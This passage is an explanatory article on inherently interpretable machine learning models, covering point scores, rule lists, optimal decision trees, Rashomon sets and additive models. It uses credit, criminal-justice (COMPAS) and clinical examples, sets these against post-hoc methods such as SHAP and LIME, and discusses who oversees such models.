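# Inherently interpretable machine learning models and the interfaces for overseeing them

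## What an inherently interpretable model is, and who examines it

An inherently interpretable model is a machine learning model whose computation a person can follow without a separate explanation. Such models are old and common. Banks, hospitals and courts use them, alongside far more complicated models, to predict from a row of data whether a borrower will repay, a patient has a disease, or a defendant will reoffend. Researchers disagree about how often interpretable models are good enough, and about how much being able to follow them helps the people accountable for the results.

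### One loan application

Take a made-up bank that refuses a loan whenever the application collects 8 points or more.

| Feature | Points if true | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a bill more than 30 days late in the past year | 5 | 5 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | 4 | 0 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | 3 | 3 |
| Three or more credit applications in the past six months | 2 | 0 |
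| Less than a year in the current job | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8** |

The applicant scores 8, so the bank refuses the loan. Anyone with the table can check the sum. They can also see that if the phone company recorded the late bill by mistake, the correct total is 3 and the bank would approve the loan. The applicant could also qualify by waiting until her credit history is two years old, when her score will drop by 3 points. The table doesn't include savings or guarantors, so a loan officer who knows of a guarantor can be sure that the score has not already counted it.

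If a model that returns only "risk 71%, refuse" replaced the table, the officer could still check that the right facts went in. She could also change one of them and run the model again, but she would learn only about the combinations she tried. She couldn't tell from the output how much the late bill counted, or whether it would count the same for somebody older or richer.

Real credit scores are built similarly. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) lists the five categories of data used in FICO, the American credit score, with their weights. Payment history counts for 35%, the size of the borrower's debts for 30%, the length of their credit history for 15%, and recently opened credit and the variety of credit types for 10% each. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) prints a complete points table for credit-card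 default. The table has six features, predicts default above 10 points, and was right on 80% of the test cases. One line adds 2 points for being female. If a man and a woman have both missed the two payments that add 5 points each, and nothing else in the table applies to them, he scores 10 and she scores 12, so the table predicts default only for her. A reader can spot that line at once. A table without it could still treat women worse through features correlated with sex, but a reader would need data as well as the table to find that out.

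The facts in the left-hand column are the model's *features*, and its output is a *prediction*. During *training*, an algorithm goes through records of past borrowers, where the bank already knows who repaid, and looks for the point values that give the smallest error. Developers then test the result on borrowers whose records were not used in training. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that turns an input into a prediction. Under that definition, a five-line table and a neural network with billions of trained numbers are both models.

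### Black boxes, and explanations made afterwards

A *black box* is a model that people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) includes both models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and models that their owners keep secret. The loan table would be a black box to the applicant if the bank refused to show it. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a typical example of the complicated kind, a fraud detector that screens about 4.2 million transactions a day using 87 features and 250 decision trees, each up to six questions deep. A tree of that depth can have 64 endings, so the 250 trees can have up to 16,000 in total, and every prediction adds up one ending from each tree.

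The usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. Two methods dominate.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which splits a single prediction into one contribution per feature. It starts from the average prediction, as if nothing were known about the applicant, adds the features one at a time, records how far the prediction moves at each step, and averages those moves over all possible orders. The contributions then add up exactly to the prediction:

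prediction = average prediction + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature *M*

If the average risk is 20% and this applicant's is 50%, SHAP might attribute 22 percentage points to the late bill and 10 to the short history, and subtract 2 for a steady job. Calculating exact values requires the prediction for every subset of the features. Five features have 32 subsets and 87 have more than 10²⁶, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model. It also needs substitute values for features not yet added, and these commonly come from other records, as though the features were unrelated.

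*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which approximates a black-box model's behaviour around one case. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, collects the black box's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions, with the closest copies counting most. The small model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only near that case. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the black box is very irregular, there may be no good linear approximation even there.

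An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what the model actually computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. Rudin describes a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data. A second model that uses race could reproduce most of the black box's predictions. The explanation drawn from that second model would then be "because they are black", even though the black box never used race.

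Showing that people work better with an explanation also doesn't prove much about whether the explanation reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a method that highlights random meaningful words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

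An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, so there seems to be no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Rudin agrees with Lundberg and Lee on this for simple models. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside a language-processing network. Researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation of which words the network draws on, until later tests cast doubt on whether they reflect its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to report how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

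### Three senses of "readable"

The definition "a person can follow it" is still imprecise. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses, and later writers have largely kept its names for them.

The strictest is *simulatability*: a person can take the facts and the model and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The loan table meets this standard, and so does a screening score for sleep apnea that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reprints. A doctor adds 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for high blood pressure and 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and subtracts 6 if the patient is a woman. Models quickly become less simulatable as they grow. Lipton notes that a decision tree, a chart of branching questions, can be too large to take in even when each prediction takes only a few steps. A full tree that asks twelve yes-or-no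 questions per case has 4,096 endings. He would call a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* asks only that each part has a meaning of its own, even if nobody could do the whole sum by hand. The standard case is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Räz (2024) observes in *ML interpretability* that the same change in a feature always changes a linear model's output by the same amount, so the weight fully describes that feature's part in the function. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) also class the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) as inherently interpretable. An EBM replaces each weight with a curve, and the reader looks up the contribution of, say, an income of 30,000 on a graph.

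The features also have to mean something, because a weight on "component 17" is no use if nobody knows what that component represents. Even a weight that is easy to understand as part of the model can mislead people about the world. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which a linear model may associate with more flu or with less, depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz treats this as a matter of understanding the world *with* a model, as opposed to understanding the model. The distinction is sound, but a bank that wants to know whether its score makes sense needs to understand both the model and the world.

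Lipton uses *algorithmic transparency* to describe the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Billa and colleagues use the term to mean that the path from input to output is open to inspection. Their example is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts a borrower's outcome from those of the most similar past borrowers. Lipton's meaning is preferable because the other overlaps with the first two senses.

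*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This isn't quite right under Lipton's definitions, because a person can add up a five-line table even if the search that produced it is poorly understood. Algorithmic transparency alone also does not make a model inherently interpretable, since a linear model with 10,000 features has a well-understood training procedure but is too large for a person to follow. Simulatability and decomposability also come in degrees. Räz argues that a model becomes less readable as the number of inputs grows, with no agreed point at which it stops being readable.

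Researchers define "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) tabulates the definitions in thirteen works. One treats the two terms as equivalent, another contrasts them, and a third makes interpretability depend on the person and explainability on the algorithm. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, call a model interpretable if they can understand its structure and explainable if they can connect that structure to known physics. Sokol and Vogt find even the distinction between built-in and post-hoc approaches vague, because someone has to judge whether a model is transparent. From here on, "interpretable" describes a model whose own computation a person can follow, and "explanation" means a post-hoc explanation unless otherwise specified.

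### Who is reading

It matters who examines the model. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) list six roles around a machine learning system, from the people who build it to those whose data went into it. In their loan example, customer-facing staff operate the system, while more senior employees decide how the lender acts on its output. The applicant is also a reader, and wants to contest the refusal or learn how to get a different answer. But three kinds of reader do most of the oversight, and they have different questions.

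The *operator* judges whether individual results are right and may override them. In the fraud case, according to *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*, analysts need the reasons feature by feature, in a form that helps them make accurate overrides faster. Operators can also use past cases to judge a result. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) presents a toolkit of explanation methods and demonstrates it with a loan officer considering an applicant named Robert. The screen shows three earlier applicants who, like him, had a very recent inquiry on their credit file. All three defaulted, and the officer turns Robert down for the time being. But the screen also shows a similarity to Robert of 0.69 for one of them and about 0.11 for the other two, so a careful officer would have treated only the first as a precedent.

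The *administrator* is responsible for how the bank has set up the model, and for monitoring and changing it. She checks whether the system is still working as intended, which she can rarely judge from single cases. Suppose refusals climb from 20% to 30% in one quarter. The applicants may have changed, a data feed may have broken and begun to mark every credit history as short, or a colleague may have edited the points. With the loan table, she can narrow the search by comparing how often each line applied this quarter and last. Other failures can't be detected from the table. Lipton mentions that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which makes them no better able to repay. If enough borrowers do this, a line that used to predict default no longer will, and she can detect the change only from the record of who repaid. A readable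 score may even encourage this behavior, a worry that Tomsett and colleagues attribute to lenders.

The *authority*, such as a financial supervisor, is an outside body with legal power to inspect. It checks whether the system is lawful and safe, and whether the bank can show that. Much of this work involves reviewing past decisions. Tomsett and colleagues note that an investigator needs the explanation from the day of the decision, so the system must either store it or regenerate it identically, and "what if" tests need the model as it was then. Meeting these requirements takes considerable resources when a model keeps updating itself. For the loan table, an archived copy and the applicant's data are enough, because anyone can redo the sum. An explanation based on random sampling may differ slightly when regenerated, so the bank would need to have kept the original.

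Researchers disagree about what to give these readers. Rudin and others would have organisations use models small enough to read, or additive models that can be read one graph at a time, wherever the stakes are high. Another group accepts neural networks but builds readable parts into them, such as a layer of named concepts that every prediction must pass through. Those who work on SHAP, LIME and their successors would let developers choose a complex model and explain it after training. Others would judge a model by its tested outcomes. Lipton, who does not adopt that view, stated it most simply: if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy, and interpretability serves no purpose.

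## The case for models small enough to read: rules, trees and point scores

Rudin thinks that when a prediction can keep someone in prison or decide their treatment, good test results aren't enough, and the people involved should be able to check how the model made it. She thinks this rarely requires giving up accuracy.

Rudin first argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box on every case would be the same function, and people could use it instead. If a simple model used as an explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and a judge can't tell which one.

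This objection is strongest against explanations that are small models approximating large ones. SHAP's contributions add up to exactly the prediction they describe, so they needn't be wrong in this sense, though they reveal little about what the model would do with a different case. Rudin objects separately to explanations that leave out too much, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. For one picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly identical, so they couldn't show why the classifier preferred one label to the other.

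She also argues that complexity and secrecy hide errors. COMPAS, a score that American courts and parole boards use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, comes with a questionnaire of more than 130 items. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Unlike the applicant with the loan table, someone scored by a secret or very complicated model may find the wrong entry and still not know whether it mattered.

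For tabular data with meaningful features, Rudin finds that neural networks and boosted trees are often no more accurate than much simpler models once analysts have prepared the data well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls learning this on the New York power grid, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. None of the complex methods they tried improved on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Power engineers could also read the logistic regression and comment on it. Their comments helped the team fix the data, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm had.

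One project can't establish a general rule, and Rudin's claim is narrower than people sometimes suggest. In her earlier paper she wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she allowed that one might exist. She suggested a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She also concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies have a financial reason to avoid them, because it's hard to charge for each use of a rule that anyone can copy.

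### COMPAS and a three-rule replacement

In 2016, a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Rodríguez then found a mistake in one of the answers on his COMPAS form. The company that makes COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't show the board how much the mistake had raised his score, and nobody corrected the mistake.

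According to The Society Pages, he made some progress by comparing his form with those of other prisoners who had similar backgrounds, and found one whose answers differed from his only on question 19. He still had to return to the board with the same faulty score and argue for release despite it. The board released him in May 2017.

Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a model that an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

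1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the CORELS list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates on the Broward data. A defendant could check the list in a few seconds. It would also predict an arrest for every 18-year-old man, even one with no record, which few judges would think fair. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that they don't recommend using the list, and that its advantage is that people can see what it computes and criticise it. The list is therefore better treated as evidence that the extra questions in COMPAS don't improve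 accuracy, at least in one county, than as a tool ready for court.

COMPAS is also an odd black box, because experts designed it by hand, without machine learning. Rudin notes that the model described in its documentation would be interpretable if the company published it. Publishing it would alone have solved much of Rodríguez's problem.

### What does COMPAS compute?

The company behind COMPAS keeps the full calculation secret, so outsiders have argued for years about how the scores are calculated. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fitted a statistical model to the Broward scores and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age with similar records. The model assumed that the score changes by the same amount with each year of age. If the relationship is actually a curve, and age is correlated with race, some of the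 leftover effect of age can look like an effect of race.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested that assumption. The practitioner's guide to COMPAS prints this formula for the risk of violence, where each w is an undisclosed weight:

violence score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

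Under a formula of this kind, the lowest score at each age should belong to people arrested for the first time with nothing else counting against them, and plotting those scores against age should give a straight line. The guide also describes the general recidivism score as linear, but Rudin and colleagues found a curve. The lowest score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. After subtracting this curve, they no longer found that the score necessarily depended on race.

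The reconstruction is based on only about 100 people. The researchers had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, so they had to assume that the people with the lowest scores had no risk factors in those areas either. The reconstruction also doesn't address ProPublica's finding that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes for Black and white defendants. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by that measure.

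The company replied that the printed formula was an informal description for practitioners and that the guide was not meant to cover transformations of the variables. This reply comes close to confirming the curve. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that it is reasonable for readers to take an equation literally.

Even the number of inputs is in dispute. Critics often give it as 137. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, formerly Northpointe, puts it at six, because most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and don't enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score. These numbers can be partly reconciled, since the score combines a few subscales, each summarising several answers. But the difference matters for Rudin's point about typing errors. With 26 entries and the same 1% error rate, about 23% of scores would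 contain a mistake, which is far fewer than 73% but still a lot of people.

The company also says that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring, but defendants don't have that access. In Wisconsin, reports to the court that include a COMPAS score must carry a warning that the company hasn't disclosed how it weighs the factors. Louisiana uses a different algorithm, and now lets most of its existing prisoners apply for parole only if it rates them low risk. One of them told ProPublica that prisoners have no idea how the scores work.

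### Why a simple model might exist

CORELS found a small model for one county's data. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) examined when to expect such a model to exist before anyone has found it.

In Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name for something he kept noticing in data, which is that very different models often fit about equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains all of these models:

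R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is the class of models under consideration, for example all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin the analyst chooses. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in F whose error is at most L(f̂) + θ. If the best tree gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, every tree that gets at most 21% wrong is in the set. The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of F in the set.

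Suppose that F contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of F, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, you need about ten times as many simple ones to be equally confident that at least one is good.

If there is a good simple model, a theorem in the same paper guarantees that looking only at simple models costs little. With probability of at least 1 − ε,

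training error of the best simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + b√(log(1/ε) / 2n)

Here γ is the margin that defines "good", b is the largest possible loss on one case, and n is the number of training cases. With 10,000 cases, b = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 0.015, so the simple model's training error is at most γ plus 1.5 percentage points above the lowest error any complex model could achieve. A matching lower bound limits how far the simple model's training error can understate its true error, and this bound is tighter when there are fewer simple models to choose from.

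Simple models aren't scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues call that example artificial. Their more realistic theorem instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that the measure of error is smooth, so that models close to each other have similar errors. A large Rashomon set then has room for many separate clusters of good models, with at least one simple model in each. The smoothness assumption rules out using a plain count of mistakes as the measure of error, because a tiny change in a score near the cut-off can flip a prediction from right to wrong.

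The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which can fail for models short enough to read. In these theorems, "simple" means only "from a smaller class". Ten constant values are enough to approximate any risk between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, but the regions where each value applies can have any shape, and a small tree may be unable to represent them. If the regions are fixed in advance, the standard error bound shrinks only with N^(−1/d), where N is the number of regions and d the number of features. With ten features, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many regions.

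Nobody can check directly whether the guarantee applies, because it depends on errors in future cases. An indirect check takes little effort. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the harder search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

### How noise helps

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are likely to be large in lending, medicine and criminal justice because outcomes in these fields are noisy. For example, whether somebody reoffends depends partly on whether they find a job next spring, which no record from today contains.

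A model that is wrong on 10% of cases has an error variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If each outcome is then flipped at random with a probability of 20%, the model is wrong on 26% of cases, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. The higher variance makes results on the training data a worse guide to results on new cases. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out records, and they switch to simpler models. As researchers added noise to four real datasets, the trees chosen by standard validation became shallower.

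Good models make up a larger share of a simpler model class. Semenova and colleagues observed this in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions. Roughly, as trees are allowed to grow deeper, the number of bad trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. Once good models are common, the earlier argument applies again, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

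The argument is therefore weakest where there is little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex network can keep gaining from more detail. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the general exception as outcomes determined by a complicated function with no randomness. Large datasets should weaken the argument too, because the penalty for variance shrinks as the number of cases grows. An analyst with ten million loans has less reason to simplify than one with five thousand. Rudin goes further in her 2025 paper and says that neural networks can't make noticeable progress on noisy problems, but the theorems don't establish that. They give reasons to expect a good simple model under certain conditions, and people have to test whether those conditions hold for a given dataset.

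### Finding the best small tree

CART, the method that Breiman and others published in 1984, can miss a good small tree because it is *greedy*. It picks the question that best separates the outcomes at that point, does the same within each branch, and never reconsiders an earlier question. Suppose that borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions is true, and that all four combinations are equally common. Half of the borrowers default whichever way you answer the first question, so a greedy method has no basis for starting with either condition. Yet a tree that asks about both, with four endings, or *leaves*, would be right every time.

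Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading CART, and that a better tree may have existed in the same data all along. The alternative is to define what counts as the best tree and search for it:

total = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ is the accuracy the analyst would give up to have one fewer leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point.

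| Tree | Training error | Penalty at 0.01 per leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 0.20 | 0.04 | **0.24** |
| 8 leaves | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The smaller tree has the lower total because four more leaves add 0.04 to the penalty and reduce the error by only 0.03. With λ = 0.005, the larger tree would have the lower total, 0.21 against 0.22. "Optimal" therefore applies only to this training data and this penalty per leaf. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and the optimal tree may do slightly worse than the other on new cases.

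Checking every tree is infeasible for all but tiny problems. *Branch and bound* avoids most of this work, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains. The algorithm divides the possible trees into groups and calculates the best total that any tree in a group could reach. If that total is worse than that of the best tree found so far, the algorithm discards the whole group without checking its trees individually.

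Suppose the best total so far is 0.24. The algorithm can rule out any tree with more than 24 leaves, because the penalty alone exceeds 0.24. Now take a half-built tree whose finished leaves already misclassify 15% of the cases, and which will have at least ten leaves when complete. Its total will be at least 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the algorithm can drop every way of completing it. And if a leaf misclassifies only 0.6% of the cases, splitting it can't lower the total, because the split would reduce the error by at most 0.006 and add at least 0.01 to the penalty. Some algorithms also store the solutions to parts of the problem. Asking about income and then age leaves the same group of borrowers as asking about age and then income, so the algorithm has to find the best subtree for that group only once.

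With theorems of this kind and fast code, CORELS found its Broward County list in under a minute and proved that no other list scored better on its objective. But Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that building optimal binary trees is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Optimising also doesn't guarantee a better tree in practice. Rudin herself mentions a commercial product from 2017 whose optimised trees often did no better than CART's.

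Numerical features make the search much larger, since a column with 10,000 different incomes has 9,999 places to split. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) addresses this with an "anytime" method, which can return a usable tree whenever the analyst stops it. *RS-ORT* (2025) applies branch and bound to trees that predict quantities, such as the size of a loss, instead of categories. SPLIT, a 2025 algorithm cited in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026), gains speed by finding near-optimal trees instead of optimal ones. Other programs can now list all the good sparse trees for a dataset so people can choose among them.

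### Point scores

Point scores are older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole in Illinois. It gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Doctors have written hundreds of scores since. Rudin describes a medical collaborator who spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand to get a score that worked.

An obvious shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round the weights. But if one weight is 1.4 and three others are 0.4, rounding keeps the first and deletes the other three, even if together they matter nearly as much. RiskSLIM, by Ustun and Rudin, searches for the best whole numbers directly. It minimises

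average logistic loss + λ × number of features with non-zero points

where each feature can get between −10 and 10 points. The logistic loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened, and large when the model was confident and wrong. With 20 features there are 21²⁰ possible tables, or about 3 × 10²⁶. RiskSLIM handles this by solving easier approximate problems and repeatedly tightening them around the whole-number solutions. It can use very large numbers of records, but only a moderate number of features if it is to finish within minutes.

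To turn points into a risk, add a fixed offset and put the sum into the logistic function:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(points + offset))

Somebody with 3 points and an offset of −4 has a sum of −1, which is the log-odds, and a risk of 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 27%. One more point raises the sum to 0 and the risk to 50%, and another raises the risk to 73%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so it changes the risk much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

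Rudin prints a RiskSLIM table for predicting arrest within three years of release. It gives 1 point for two or more prior arrests, 1 for being 18 to 24 at release, and −1 for being 40 or older, and has two other lines about past arrests. If neither of those two applies, a 22-year-old with two prior arrests has 2 points and a risk of 73%. At 45, the same person would have 0 points and a risk of 27%. Anyone who thinks age should matter less can point to the two age lines that produce the difference.

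FasterRisk, from 2022, is quicker than RiskSLIM because it improves the points for one feature at a time. *RegScore* (2025) prints point tables from both algorithms for pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The FasterRisk table starts from 4 and subtracts 3 for a low score on an existing risk scale, 3 for a pulmonary artery within a certain range of sizes, and 2 if there is no fluid around the heart. A patient with all three, and neither of the findings that add points, scores −4, which means a risk of about 2%. A large angle in the wall between the heart's chambers adds 4 points in this table and 9 in RiskSLIM's, so a doctor shouldn't read either number as a fact about the heart.

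### A score in hospital use: 2HELPS2B

Seizures in intensive care often cause no visible convulsions, and doctors can detect these only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a meta-analysis of more than 20,000 critically ill adults in which continuous EEG found such seizures, either brief or prolonged, in about 16%. Continuous EEG needs equipment and specialists that many hospitals lack. The 2HELPS2B score, developed with RiskSLIM, helps doctors decide how long to monitor each patient.

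The doctor gives 1 point for an earlier seizure, 1 for each of four abnormal patterns in the first stretch of EEG, and 2 for a fifth pattern, brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may themselves be small seizures. With an offset of −3, the seizure risk is about 5% for a patient with no points, 27% for one with 2 points and 73% for one with 4.

In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the score on 670 short, routine recordings made at a hospital in Taiwan between October 2018 and March 2023. An earlier seizure was the most common of the score's risk factors. Seizures were most frequent among patients whose recordings showed either a seizure in progress or the brief rhythmic bursts, which fits the decision to give the bursts double points. But doctors had ordered more than three quarters of the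 recordings because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness. Such patients have a high underlying risk, so a hospital can't assume that the printed percentages will hold for its own patients, and should compare them with the seizure rates it observes.

Better detection also hasn't yet improved survival. In a Swiss trial of 364 patients, continuous recording picked up more seizures than two 20-minute sessions, but mortality after six months was similar. This makes a quick score attractive for rationing scarce equipment. It also shows that how much an accurate, readable prediction helps depends on the treatment that follows from it.

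### Newer scoring algorithms

RiskSLIM and FasterRisk both need yes-or-no features, as *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes, so someone must first divide age into bands, and a patient can gain or lose a whole point on a birthday. Banding can also turn one question into many features. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions instead of the number of features, which matters more to a busy nurse. It also optimises how well the score ranks patients, whereas RiskSLIM optimises the probabilities. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) optimises the quality of the resulting decisions, on the grounds that a well-calibrated score can still lead to poor ones.

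Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build a score by boosting, in which each new rule corrects errors left by the previous ones. On twelve datasets, the resulting scores were competitive in accuracy with regression-based methods. The method needed 60% fewer rules on average than AutoScore, an existing method for building clinical scores, when predicting yes-or-no outcomes, but only 16% fewer when predicting the time until an event.

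## The case for additive models, which show one graph per factor

An *additive model* replaces the points of a score with a curve for each feature, so risk can rise slowly between the ages of 50 and 65 and faster after that, instead of jumping on a birthday. Statisticians developed these models in the 1980s. Newer versions also include terms for a few pairs of features:

log-odds = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + a few pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

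β is a constant, the baseline. Each *shape function* f₁, f₂ and so on gives one feature's contribution at each of its values, and fits on a line graph. A pair term gives the contribution of two features in combination, and fits on a heat map, a grid whose colours stand for numbers. The logistic function then turns the total into a probability, as it does for RiskSLIM's points.

The contributions are in log-odds because probabilities added together can exceed 1. InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, part of the manual for a free Microsoft package that builds additive models, gives the example of two features that each contribute 0.6, which would make a probability of 1.2.

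Advocates of additive models point out that the graphs are the model. The software stores each curve as a table with one number for each small range of values. To make a prediction, it looks up one number in each table, adds these numbers to the baseline and applies the logistic function. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* includes a short program that does only this and gets the same probabilities as the full package. You could also calculate these probabilities from the printed graphs with a ruler, apart from small reading errors.

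A graph of SHAP values looks similar to an additive model's graph but contains less information. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, plotted SHAP values for a boosted-tree model of survival on the *Titanic*. Passengers with the same value of a feature often had quite different SHAP values for it, because the feature's contribution also depended on other features, and the plot didn't show which ones. In an additive model without pairs, age contributes the same amount for everyone of the same age.

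InterpretML's graphs leave out the contribution for missing values, though the software prints a warning about this. If many applicants don't state their income, a bank has to look up the contribution for a missing income in the stored table.

### Scoring one applicant

Suppose a bank's model uses missed payments in the past year, yearly income, and a pair term that combines them. The bank refuses a loan when the risk of default is 25% or more, or log-odds of about −1.1 or higher. An applicant has missed two payments and earns 40,000.

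| Term | Applicant | If she had missed one payment | If she earned 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Missed payments | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Income | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Missed payments and income together | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| **Total log-odds** | **−0.7** | **−1.5** | **−0.8** |
| **Risk** | **33%** | **18%** | **31%** |

Her total is −0.7, so her risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 33%, and the bank refuses. The pair term adds to her risk because, in this bank's records, people who missed payments despite a decent income defaulted more often than the two curves alone predict.

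To be approved, she needs a total about 0.4 lower. If the bank recorded one of the missed payments by mistake, correcting the error lowers her risk to 18% and reverses the decision. A raise to 60,000 isn't enough, because it lowers the income term by 0.2 but raises the pair term by 0.1. If both graphs are flat above 60,000, a larger raise wouldn't get her the loan either. Someone who looked only at the income graph would overestimate how much a raise helps her.

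### How an EBM learns its curves

The EBM, released as part of the InterpretML package (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019, *InterpretML*), builds its curves from very small decision trees. The software first divides each numerical feature into bins, up to 1,024 by default (InterpretML, *Hyperparameters*). The finished curve is therefore a staircase, usually with steps too small to notice.

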